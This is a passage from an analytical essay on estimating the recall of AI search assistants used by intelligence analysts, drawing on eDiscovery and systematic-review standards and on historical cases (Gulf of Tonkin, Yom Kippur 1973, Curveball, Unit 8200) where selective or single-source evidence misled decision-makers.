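The greater overlap makes the estimate much worse but also makes it look more precise, so the usual margin of error does not reveal the mistake. Webster and Kemp derive exact formulas for the average number of unseen items and its standard deviation, assuming that every possible total was equally likely beforehand. With 12 reports in common, the formulas give 18 unseen reports with a standard deviation of about 11. With 18 in common, they give about 2.6 with a standard deviation of 2.5.

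Searches that find different kinds of reports cause the opposite error. If a keyword search is best at finding reports the assistant misses, the two searches might share only eight reports, and the estimated total would be 78. This error is safer because it encourages people to keep looking. But the second search that finds the most missed reports isn't the best one for estimating how many were missed.

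More complex statistical models can account for some of these patterns, but the estimate then depends on the model chosen. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes estimates of the number of articles missing from two medical reviews. The estimates for the first were 82 with a hand-picked model and 127 with an automated method, and those for the second were 140 and 188. Such estimates also cover only articles that the searches had some chance of finding. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses a related formula to estimate what its own sampling has not yet found, warns of this limit and notes that the formula tends to underestimate.

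All three methods require someone to work outside the assistant, whether by drawing random reports from the store, finding relevant ones another way or running a separate search. If the assistant is the analysts' only route to the evidence, their agency may therefore be unable to find out what the assistant misses, unless someone else, such as an audit team, has kept direct access.

### What courts and lawyers accept

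Lawyers have a strong reason to measure misses, because the side that receives the documents wants to know whether the search was thorough. Many lawyers treat a review as complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the AI review software vendor Relativity, call this a misconception. They argue that the target should depend on what is at stake, and that both sides should agree in advance how to measure success.

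They recommend testing a generative AI reviewer on a random sample of about 1,000 documents before using it on the whole collection, and usually testing the results again at the end. The people who check the sample should not know at first how the software classified each document. The team may need to repeat the test if the instructions, the model or the collection changes substantially. In an intelligence service, the collection grows every day and suppliers often update their models, so a single test before launch would soon be out of date.

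Even a large sample may leave wide uncertainty. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. The lawyers sample 1,500 of the documents the software rejected and find ten relevant ones. Estimated recall is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 83%. The true uncertainty is wider, because the calculation treats the 10,000 as exact when it is also estimated from a sample.

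Teams commonly estimate recall repeatedly and stop the first time the estimate passes their goal, a practice described in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021). This can also make a poor search look adequate. If a review that has not reached the goal has a 10% chance of passing each check by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent checks. An agency that kept retesting its assistant until it passed would run the same risk.

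ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* argues that testing only the discarded documents, as some lawyers do, is inadequate, and that lawyers should also sample the documents that human reviewers accepted or rejected. For an intelligence assistant, this would mean checking the reports that the model read but left out as well as those the search never returned.

The courts haven't set a general standard. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a case in which the court let Uber examine samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute which items were relevant. It notes that other courts have also ordered parties to disclose samples of relevant and irrelevant material. By March 2026, according to Cameron (2026) in *Comment*, no court had issued an opinion on using generative AI to review and produce documents. Cameron had watched a mock hearing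 in which the judge accepted an AI review because of its recall and precision figures. Cameron thought that relying on those figures was the problem. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* lists how to measure and report error rates among the questions courts had yet to settle.

One reason for caution is that recall depends on who decides what is relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) re-examined a test on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. Against those judgements, a generative AI tool had 87.7% recall (interval 77.9% to 94.2%), and an older machine-learning process had 64.4% (interval 52.3% to 75.3%).

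The comparison was unfair. The older process counted a document only if junior lawyers also judged it relevant, and they had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' filter to both tools, the older one had 64% recall and the generative AI tool had 59.5%. Without the filter, recall was 97.2% for the older tool and 88% for the generative AI tool. An intelligence agency could make the same mistake by comparing an assistant's raw search results with reports that an analyst has already sifted.

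Even the same expert can judge a document differently the second time. Cormack and Grossman cite a case in which one person judged documents twice. Of the documents the person marked as relevant at least once, they marked only 60% to 81% as relevant both times, depending on the category. Small differences in measured recall between two assistants may therefore mean very little.

Lawyers still have one advantage over intelligence services because the opposing side will look for gaps. Inside an agency, there may be nobody with a similar reason to ask what the assistant left out.

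### What medical reviewers accept

Medical reviewers usually aim for higher recall than lawyers. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* gives at least 95% recall as the usual benchmark when software helps screen studies. But of 96 published reviews in which software excluded records that no human had read, 57 did not state how the researchers decided when to stop reading. Only seven discussed the biases or limitations of excluding records this way.

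Knowing when to stop screening is hard because nobody knows how many relevant studies remain. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that reviewers should be able to state a target recall and how confident they are that they have reached it. Few available methods allow this. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* tested 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of records from real reviews. Only one reliably reached its recall target, and it did so by having people read more records than necessary.

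Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, is now testing AI tools during updates of its own reviews. Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, sets out two reasons to drop a screening tool:

- Its measured recall is below 80%.
- The upper end of its 95% interval is below 95%, so that even an optimistic reading falls short.

An assistant that found 13 of 20 known reports would fail both tests, with recall of 65% and an upper limit of 82%. One that found 18 of 20 would pass both, with recall of 90% and an upper limit of about 97%, but its lower limit would be about 70%. These tests are good for dropping poor tools early, but passing them on a small sample does not show that a tool is safe to rely on.

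The Cochrane study will also run automated tasks ten times within a day to see whether recall is stable. An intelligence agency should probably do the same, because an assistant may cite different reports when two analysts ask it the same question.

The thresholds come from what people expect of AI, not from evidence about how much harm missed studies do. They draw on Flemyng's 2025 survey, *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, which had 92 respondents. Respondents typically gave figures between 85% and 95% for recall in searching and screening, but some were confused about what recall and precision meant. Cochrane advises its authors to follow *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, in which Thomas and Hair say there is still no consensus on how well a tool should perform or how confident reviewers should be. They say that anyone who uses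 AI for screening should validate it within the review, and not rely only on tests done elsewhere. For an intelligence service, the equivalent would be to test an assistant on the service's own reports and questions.

### Why rare warnings are the hardest to measure

If one in 20 relevant reports is oddly worded, an assistant with 95% recall could miss all of the oddly worded ones. The agency therefore needs a separate estimate for them, which is hard to get with any of the methods.

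Random sampling requires very large samples when relevant documents are rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calculates that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, that means reading about 38,500 documents. The example collection has only 50 relevant reports, and staff would have to read nearly nine-tenths of it, even after adjusting the calculation for that small total. If only one report contains the warning, they would have to read 95,000 of the 100,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

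Known-item tests can run short of examples, since an agency may have only five past warnings of the right kind. If the assistant finds all five, the agency can be 95% confident only that the assistant's recall for such reports is at least 55%. The next warning may also look quite different from those five, particularly if the adversary has learned how they leaked.

Capture-recapture fails because the odd reports tend to escape both searches. Suppose the assistant and an analyst's keyword search each find two-thirds of the 45 ordinary reports, independently of each other, and none of the five odd ones. The method will estimate a total of about 45, which is right for the ordinary reports, but the analyst won't be able to tell from the result that the other five exist.

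More testing can narrow the uncertainty about ordinary reports much faster than the uncertainty about warnings. An analyst who asks about the brigade and sees no warning should therefore allow for a low d as well as a typical one. If d could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.60, the chance that the brigade is about to move, given no warning, is between 4.5% and 9.3%, and the analyst should report that range to the decision-maker.

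## What happened when one office controlled the raw intelligence?

Two cases from long before AI assistants show what can go wrong when leaders depend on one office for raw intelligence. In August 1964, the NSA gave US leaders a mistaken translation that helped convince them that North Vietnam had attacked American ships, and it played down reports that contradicted this. In October 1973, Israel's leaders believed that secret listening devices in Egypt had picked up no sign of war, but the devices had been off for most of the week. In both cases, people close to the raw intelligence knew things that the leaders did not. Historians still disagree about whether officials misled the leaders deliberately.

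### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On August 2, 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the USS Maddox, an American destroyer that was collecting signals intelligence off the coast. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave him a legal justification for expanding the war in Vietnam.

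The second attack never happened. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, the NSA historian Robert Hanyok reconstructed the night from the agency's files and found that the North Vietnamese navy had spent it salvaging two boats damaged on August 2. The article appeared in a classified journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), some senior officials tried to block publication before the NSA released the article and more than 140 other documents in late 2005.

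A Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam and a navy one at San Miguel in the Philippines supplied the important intercepts. Both reported to the NSA, where a team of perhaps fewer than ten people worked 12 to 16 hours a day. Some of its linguists had left language school only a year or two earlier. San Miguel normally sent the original Vietnamese text soon after each report, but only to a small group of signals intelligence units, so officials at the White House or the Pentagon could read a translation but had no easy way to check it.

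The first mistake came before the shooting, when the marines at Phu Bai intercepted part of a message about military operations and urgently warned that North Vietnam was planning to attack the destroyers. The message named no target. Analysts at San Miguel read the same message as an instruction to refuel a damaged boat, but they gave their report a lower priority and issued it about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing.

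At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that the boats it had named were about to be towed away for repairs. The NSA didn't withdraw the warning, but suggested that other boats had attacked from a base further south. Hanyok calculates that those boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour, 58% faster than their top speed.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the destroyers, soon doubted much of what his crews had reported. Pilots overhead had seen no enemy boats, and most of the torpedoes reported on sonar turned out to be noise from the destroyers' own sharp turns. Then, on the afternoon of August 4 in Washington, the NSA issued a translation in which the North Vietnamese appeared to report that they had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five pieces of evidence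 for the attack, two of which came from this one translation.

Hanyok found that the NSA had probably made the translation by joining two separate messages. San Miguel had reported them separately, and the second had its own serial number. In San Miguel's version of the first, the North Vietnamese had lost two "comrades" rather than two ships, probably a reference to casualties from August 2. The first message was also too early to describe the battle, because a radio station had it ready to send barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, and someone else must have written, encoded and sent the information to that station first. The second message probably described American flares and shells seen from the coast.

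The NSA's analysts had been unsure whether the first message referred to that night. Hanyok, drawing on one linguist's recollections, describes their decision as a mental "coin toss". Officials who received the translation had no way of knowing about this doubt, and the translation didn't show the times that would have revealed the problem.

### What the NSA left out of its accounts

Over the next few days the NSA issued summaries of the intercepts, and in October one of its officers, Lieutenant Colonel Delmar Lang, completed a chronology. Hanyok found 122 relevant SIGINT products, such as reports and translations, but the NSA had included only 15 of them in the official account.

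The selection in the chronology was just as narrow. Hanyok identified 59 products from August 3 to 6 that bore on the supposed second attack, and Lang used six:

- Share of relevant products included = 6 ÷ 59 ≈ 10%
- Relevant products left out = 59 − 6 = 53

All six could suggest that North Vietnam meant to attack. The other 53 included reports about the salvage work and orders to North Vietnamese boats to stay away from the Americans.

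Even so, the chronology looked thorough. Its timeline was cross-referenced to numbered documents, and it reproduced the coded message and the Vietnamese text for most of the intercepts. The main exception was the translation about the two ships, which appeared without either.

The earlier summaries were harder to check because they did not cite the reports they drew on. In one, the NSA supported its case with the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy". Hanyok traced this to a message that instead told the North Vietnamese that a certain boat must mobilise when they met the enemy.

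The chronology went to only ten recipients at first, but it later became the NSA's standard source for answering Congress. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee investigated in 1968, both McNamara and the committee received the chronology's contents. Many senators remained sceptical, but they and McNamara were arguing from the same selection of intercepts. The NSA used the chronology again in 1975, when another Senate committee asked about the incident. According to Hanyok, the NSA never offered either committee the other 90% of the material.

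### The dispute over Hanyok's findings

Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, replied in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He agreed that there had been no second attack and found Hanyok's criticism of the translation convincing. But he denied that the NSA had mishandled or skewed the intelligence or kept it from the administration.

Giles's most important point is that the NSA sent its reporting, apart from the chronology, to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the DIA. An NSA manager from the time recalled that officials wanted all the intercepts so they could do their own analysis. Giles adds that Johnson himself learned of the uncertainty about "comrades" and "boats", and that in 1972 the NSA's deputy director gave a senior Senate staff member access to all the agency's material on the incident.

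In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, Hanyok (2006) argued that the Vietnamese word for "comrades" could not reasonably mean "boats", so whoever told Johnson otherwise had misinformed him. He did not directly answer the point about who had received the reports, and some of his own evidence supports Giles. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the US commander in the Pacific, had seen the San Miguel report about "comrades", and it was one reason for his doubts. Hanyok's original claim that officials received only intelligence supporting an attack therefore seems too strong.

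However, officials may miss a report they've been sent, especially on a night when messages are pouring in. They also had the NSA's own summaries. In one, the agency said the intercepts "irrefutably" showed that North Vietnamese boats had taken part in planned combat. A busy reader would have had little reason to look for the reports behind that statement.

Giles also argues that the air strikes were based mainly on the crews' reports. He quotes McNamara as telling the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts justified the decision but were "not the deciding factor". Hanyok points out that Senator Stuart Symington spoke those words and McNamara only agreed. But McNamara had just said he would have reached the same conclusions without the intercepts, so the correction only slightly weakens Giles's argument.

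The translation can't have been the reason for Johnson's first decision to strike, because he had approved a strike by 2:00 p.m. in Washington and the NSA issued the translation at 2:33 p.m. But later that afternoon McNamara and Sharp were still discussing whether there had been an attack at all, and McNamara wanted to be certain before the planes took off. A telephone transcript shows that the translation settled the matter for Sharp, who said it "pins it down better than anything so far". The translation seems to have removed the main remaining reason to delay the strike.

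Giles says the chronology was for internal historical use and that official chronologies already existed. Hanyok cites a memo of August 31, 1964, that proposed a joint review by the NSA and the DIA, to be finished within 30 to 45 days. The chronology appeared 44 days after the memo. Whatever the chronology's original purpose, Congress eventually had to rely on it.

The two men also disagree about the missing Vietnamese text. Giles suggests the NSA may have passed it to the DIA or destroyed it routinely because it could not store everything. Hanyok replies that the agency's rules allowed it to destroy raw intercepts, but the missing items are a numbered San Miguel translation and attachments to two numbered reports. He says they are the only products of this kind missing from the records. In December 1967 the DIA's director wrote that the original intercepts were still in storage in Maryland.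 Nobody has established what happened to them.

The hardest question is whether the NSA's staff slanted the evidence on purpose. Hanyok called the summaries "deliberately skewed" but found no document ordering this, and he rejected the idea that the administration had pressed the staff to do it. He thought they probably believed the attack had happened and explained away the evidence against it. Giles says they were struggling to reconcile the intercepts with the crews' reports and were in no position to contradict eyewitnesses. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because people who sincerely believe something can choose evidence as one-sidedly as people who intend to deceive. A reader who sees only the chosen evidence can't tell which of the two happened.

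Others could have caught the mistakes. San Miguel had its own translations, and some NSA analysts had doubts, as did senior officials at the CIA and the State Department. But Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later said that he and his colleagues had been told to give the facts without commenting on the quality of the evidence. More time would also have helped. On September 18, two other American destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at what they took to be attacking boats. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search of the area the next morning. The searchers found no wreckage or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate.

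### Israel's listening devices, October 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur. The war killed 2,656 Israelis. Israel's leaders had expected at least 48 hours' warning, partly because of what they called the "special means of collection". The details are still classified, but according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), these were reportedly battery-powered devices attached to telephone and cable lines outside Cairo, which could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood.

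Uri Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, argues that Israel's leaders were mistaken about whether the devices were operating. He calls this mistake the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise its reserves in time.

The leaders had some reason to trust the devices. In May 1973 Egyptian troop movements looked like preparations for war, and the devices helped show that they were an exercise, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. But this may have been a weaker test than it seemed, because Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had intended to attack that month and put it off at Syria's request, according to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025).

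That summer the Egyptians found some Israeli listening equipment. To protect the rest, the army restricted its use and gave the head of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, sole authority to switch it on. The caution was reasonable, because Israel would lose any device Egypt found, and replacing the batteries would require a commando raid.

In the last week before the war, Zeira's own officers wanted to use the devices. Colonel Menachem Digli, who ran collection, told Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, that he had asked to use them two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday. According to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*, Zeira explained that he would switch them on only when he felt uncertain. Apart from two short periods, he had no doubt that Egypt was holding an exercise.

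Zeira also told the commission that certain excellent sources were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. But his rule about uncertainty made the devices poor insurance, because they could have corrected him only if he was already unsure, and the greatest danger was that he would be confident and wrong.

The leaders thought the devices were on. On Friday, October 5, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the talk on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. Dayan told the commission that he had been absolutely certain the devices were working, and that this was a large part of why he thought Egypt could not prepare for war without Israel knowing.

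The chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. According to the commander of Israel's SIGINT unit, Elazar had asked Zeira twice that week whether he was using every source, and Zeira had said yes. Elazar later said he knew what the devices could do, so when they produced no sign of war, he concluded that everything was fine.

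The leaders had other evidence. King Hussein of Jordan had warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, in person, and foreign intelligence sources had sent 11 other warnings in September. Aerial photographs showed unprecedented Egyptian preparations, and Soviet advisers' families were leaving Egypt and Syria. Bar-Joseph believes the supposed silence of the devices made all this seem less alarming.

Military intelligence was then Israel's only source of intelligence analysis, so no other office could weigh the evidence differently. Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* that Dayan said he never heard an estimate that disputed Zeira's. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the commission that his agency was "not a forum for assessments". The officers who ran the devices could have told the leaders that the devices were off, but Dayan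 said he first heard this from Digli's testimony.

Zeira's directorate also chose which reports to pass on. Israel National News' *Yom Kippur War* describes testimony that one report never reached the chief of staff because it seemed illogical. No law set out which reports he had to receive, so intelligence commanders used their own judgement. The commission recommended dismissing both Zeira and Elazar, and Israel later changed how it checks its intelligence assessments.

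### Did Zeira mislead his superiors?

Zeira told the commission that his answer to Dayan had not referred to the devices. He also said he did not usually pass decisions within his own authority up to his superiors. Bar-Joseph thinks Zeira knew his superiors were mistaken and deliberately did not correct them, though he doubts that historians will fully explain why.

The people involved also disagree about when the devices were on:

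| Account | When the devices were on before the war |
|---|---|
| Digli, in charge of collection | From about midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the war |
| Yossi Langotsky, commander of the unit that ran the devices | Overnight from Thursday to early Friday, for a technical check |
| Zeira | From Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday |

Zeira said in 2013 that he had a document from the operator to prove his account, and that the operator had heard nothing significant. The historian Yigal Kipnis also believes that this was more than a technical check. He cites a telegram listing the lines the operator had listened to and the few unimportant things he had heard.

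If Zeira is right, "totally quiet" was a fair description of the previous night. If Langotsky is right, the devices had been off for at least three hours when Zeira said it, and if Digli is right, they had not yet been turned on. But even Zeira's account would not justify Elazar and Dayan's belief that the devices had been on all week.

In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Adam Raz concludes from the evidence that the devices were off and that Zeira misled his superiors. But he thinks Dayan knew the devices were off and that Zeira was serving Dayan's policy. Raz argues that Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to attack first and Israel to hold them on a new defensive line. This contradicts Dayan's sworn testimony. If Raz is right, Zeira misled Elazar and others, such as Meir, but not Dayan.

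### Would the devices have given warning?

Raz also asks how likely the devices were to have given a warning in time. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for SIGINT on the Egyptian front, says there was no chance they would have added to what Israel already knew. Kipnis points out that the Egyptians knew Israel was listening. They gave the order to switch from exercise to attack at the last minute and delivered it by hand in paper envelopes.

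Uri Naaman, then a young intelligence officer, remembers that when the devices were finally turned on, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for a real war. Zeira told the commission that the devices gave no sign of this until the war began. Bar-Joseph accepts that nobody can know what the devices would have picked up earlier in the week. But he says the people who believed in them had good reason to, because they had used them before.

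The devices' silence meant nothing while they were off, and if Shapira and Kipnis are right, it would have meant little even if they had been on all week. Dayan and Elazar would therefore have overrated it in either case. Bar-Joseph finds it paradoxical that devices meant to prevent a surprise attack made one easier. If Israel had never owned them, its leaders might have worried more about the other warnings.

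### How far the comparison with an AI assistant goes

These cases can show how intelligent, experienced people misread evidence when they couldn't see how someone had selected it. We can't use them to estimate how often one office's control of raw intelligence leads to disaster, because historians chose to study them for their bad endings. The outcomes might also have been much the same without the mistakes. Johnson's officials had drafted a similar resolution two months before the incident, and Israel had ample warning from other sources.

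Lang's chronology resembles an assistant's answer with good citations. A reader could open each numbered document but had no list of the 53 products Lang left out. McNamara and the senators relied on the same chronology, much as an analyst and a supervisor might rely on the same assistant. But the chronology was worse than the 31 sound reports in the earlier example, because some of its six products were themselves misleading.

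The Israeli case is closer to that of an assistant that finds nothing. Bar-Joseph notes that the leaders asked what the devices were picking up, but not whether they were on. An analyst who asks an assistant for signs of an attack could easily make the same mistake. If the assistant has lost permission to read the store that holds the agent's reports about "the furniture", it may answer that it found no sign of movement. An agency could reduce this risk by having the assistant list the stores it searched and the date of the latest report in each.

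The comparison is weakest on motive. Zeira knew that the devices were off, and the NSA's staff may have chosen their evidence to support a conclusion. An assistant that misses the furniture report because of the report's odd wording isn't protecting a career or an earlier judgement. An assistant is also easier to investigate, because an agency can ask it the same question a hundred times and compare the answers, which isn't possible with the NSA's "coin toss".

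An assistant could be worse in another respect. In both historical cases, somebody knew what the leaders were missing. San Miguel had its own translations, and Digli knew the devices were off and complained several times a day. Hanyok could uncover the NSA's omissions 37 years later because most of the reports were still in the archive and he could search it himself. If an assistant is the only route to the evidence, there may be nobody to complain, because nobody has read the reports it leaves out.

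## What happened when an assessment rested on one source or one system?

Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its intelligence agencies had about 100 reports of mobile biological weapons plants, and nearly all of them came from one man who had made the story up. Before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Israel's signals intelligence unit had reorganised itself around data and AI, and some former officers partly blame that change for the surprise. But Israeli analysts and border sentries had reported the danger, and their superiors mostly didn't believe them, so the case is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem.

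### Iraq: one informant and almost 100 reports

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it could make them in mobile plants. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no evidence of such plants. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed the last of its biological weapons by 1992.

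The agencies had relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer with the codename "Curveball". German intelligence held and questioned him but would not let American analysts question him. It passed his statements to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the DIA that collected intelligence from human sources. That service sent other US agencies almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005). President Bush had appointed the commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out why the agencies had been wrong.

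Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officials saw the service as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts could check whether his account was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he said he was. In its July 2004 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee called the service's attitude a "serious lapse", and the WMD Commission agreed.

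As the reports accumulated, the agencies described the threat with growing certainty:

- In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it.
- In October 2001 CIA weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents.
- In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production.
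- In October 2002 the estimate stated that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

Curveball was the main source throughout, but only the first of these statements made clear that there was a single source. According to the text on OnTheIssues, a website about US politics, the Senate committee concluded that the claim that Iraq had biological weapons overstated what the agencies knew, and that the estimate did not explain the uncertainties. The commission found a similar problem in the president's daily briefing, where a steady run of short articles on one subject looked like growing confirmation, even when every article drew on the same source.

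### Counting origins, not reports

Three other people also described mobile plants, but each provided only one report:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA recalled them in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He took back his account in October 2003 |
| A man linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
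| A fourth source | 1 | The commission considered this source problematic too |

The estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". That was literally true, but about 97% of the reports came from Curveball.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that the plants exist, which is odds of 1 to 4. The analyst also thinks a source is three times as likely to describe the plants if they exist as if they don't. Each independent source then multiplies the odds by three:

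- With four independent sources, the odds are 81 to 4, or a 95% chance.
- With one source, the odds are 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, whether the source provides one report or 100.
- With Curveball and two much weaker sources, who each multiply the odds by only 1.2, the chance is 52%.

A long series of reports from one person might deserve slightly more weight than one report, because liars sometimes contradict themselves. But it provides far less confidence than separate witnesses would.

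An AI assistant could easily make an assessment that rests on one source look well supported. If it cites 31 genuine reports about the missile brigade and 28 of them come from one agent, the analyst sees 31 sound citations. An assistant could also help by grouping its citations by original source, which is tedious for a person to do. But it would need a consistent label for each source across the reports, and intelligence services often hide sources' identities to protect people.

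### Support that didn't support much

In December 2002 an assistant to the CIA's deputy director listed the reasons for believing Curveball. Curveball had given technical details, and other intelligence showed that places he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents about "mobile fermentation". American contractors had supposedly replicated his design and found it worked, and another émigré had reported something similar.

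Most of this evidence was compatible with a well-informed lie. A CIA officer who distrusted Curveball argued that the evidence about places showed only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work. The replication may never have happened. Aftergood (2006) reports in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. The other émigré was the asylum seeker who later took back his account.

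The analysts also explained away evidence against Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across a path that he said the mobile plants used. The analysts speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to deceive them. When years of UN inspections turned up no mobile plants, the CIA told a senior policymaker that this showed the plants were "well hidden".

If analysts treat both a sighting and a failed search as support, neither result can change their minds. The analysts on Iraq had some excuse, since Iraq had hidden much of its weapons work before 1991. The commission thought their initial suspicion was reasonable but had hardened into a presumption.

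Curveball helped confirm his own story. In spring 2003 American-led forces found two trailers in Iraq, and the CIA called them probable mobile weapons plants. When Curveball saw photographs, he pointed out parts that he said resembled those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

### A warning in a separate document

Defense HUMINT told other agencies in May 2002 that the man linked to the Iraqi National Congress was a fabricator. But it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it. Analysts had to remember the warning, and they couldn't always tell from a report who the source was.

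By July 2002 analysts were using his report again. It contributed to the October estimate and to the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell gave to the UN Security Council in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended two meetings to check the speech. He said nothing and later explained that he had not known the passage came from this man.

An assistant could fail in the same way. If an analyst asks about mobile plants, a similarity search will probably find the report. It may not find a notice that says only that a numbered source is unreliable, because the notice doesn't mention weapons. Storing the warning with the report would be better, because the assistant then couldn't retrieve one without the other. Defense HUMINT had begun attaching such notices electronically by the time the commission reported.

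The agencies still had no system for tracing which finished assessments relied on a particular report. An agency that uses an assistant should therefore log which reports the assistant used for each answer. If a source turns out to be lying, the agency could then contact everyone who received an answer based on that source's reports.

### What the doubters didn't know

Several people had doubts about Curveball. In May 2000 a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA met him for a medical check. German intelligence had said Curveball couldn't meet Americans partly because he didn't speak English, but the official found he spoke it very well. Curveball also seemed to have a hangover. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still thought much of his reporting was true.

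That autumn, a German intelligence representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator and had had a nervous breakdown. The division chief says he passed this on but considered it "no big deal" because he assumed there were other sources. If the estimate had stated how much it relied on Curveball, he might have understood how serious the warning was.

Bringing the facts together did not settle the matter either. On December 19, 2002, a CIA officer from the division argued at a meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst insisted he was reliable, and seems to have won. The assistant to the deputy director who had called the meeting understood how important Curveball was, but trusted the analyst as the expert on the case. His summary of the meeting played down the doubts.

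The division chief says he then warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and mentioned the problem to Tenet the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet denied that he and the division chief had discussed Curveball. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some of the doubts, but not that he had heard them in full. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them.

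In an email released with the Senate report, a CIA official wrote that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning" if a colleague honestly had reservations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*. The newspaper found no evidence that anybody gave the warning.

Direct access to Curveball would probably have helped. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency concluded that he had invented his reports. But by then the CIA also had travel records showing that he was abroad at the time of a fatal weapons plant accident he claimed to have witnessed, so an interview in 2002 might have been less conclusive.

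Original evidence is also useless if nobody examines it. The CIA had reports that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger, and in October 2002 a journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal. State Department analysts soon warned that the documents might be fake, but CIA analysts took months to obtain copies. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, it immediately saw that they were forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

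The commission mainly blamed the analysts' strong assumptions about Iraq for the intelligence failure on biological weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements. A better record of sources would have made those assumptions easier to challenge, but someone would still have had to challenge them.

### Israel: a unit reorganised around data

On October 7, 2023, Hamas-led militants killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Much of the criticism has concerned Unit 8200, which collects signals intelligence for the Israeli military. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation of the unit, draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of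 whom spoke anonymously.

The Iraq case shows why it is worth counting a claim's origins, so the table gives the number of people the newspaper cites for each claim. The same person may be the source for several claims.

| Claim | People cited |
|---|---|
| By October 7, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, double the figure a decade earlier | 1 |
| The unit cut Arabic specialists, removed leaders who resisted AI and closed some groups that did not work on data mining | 3 |
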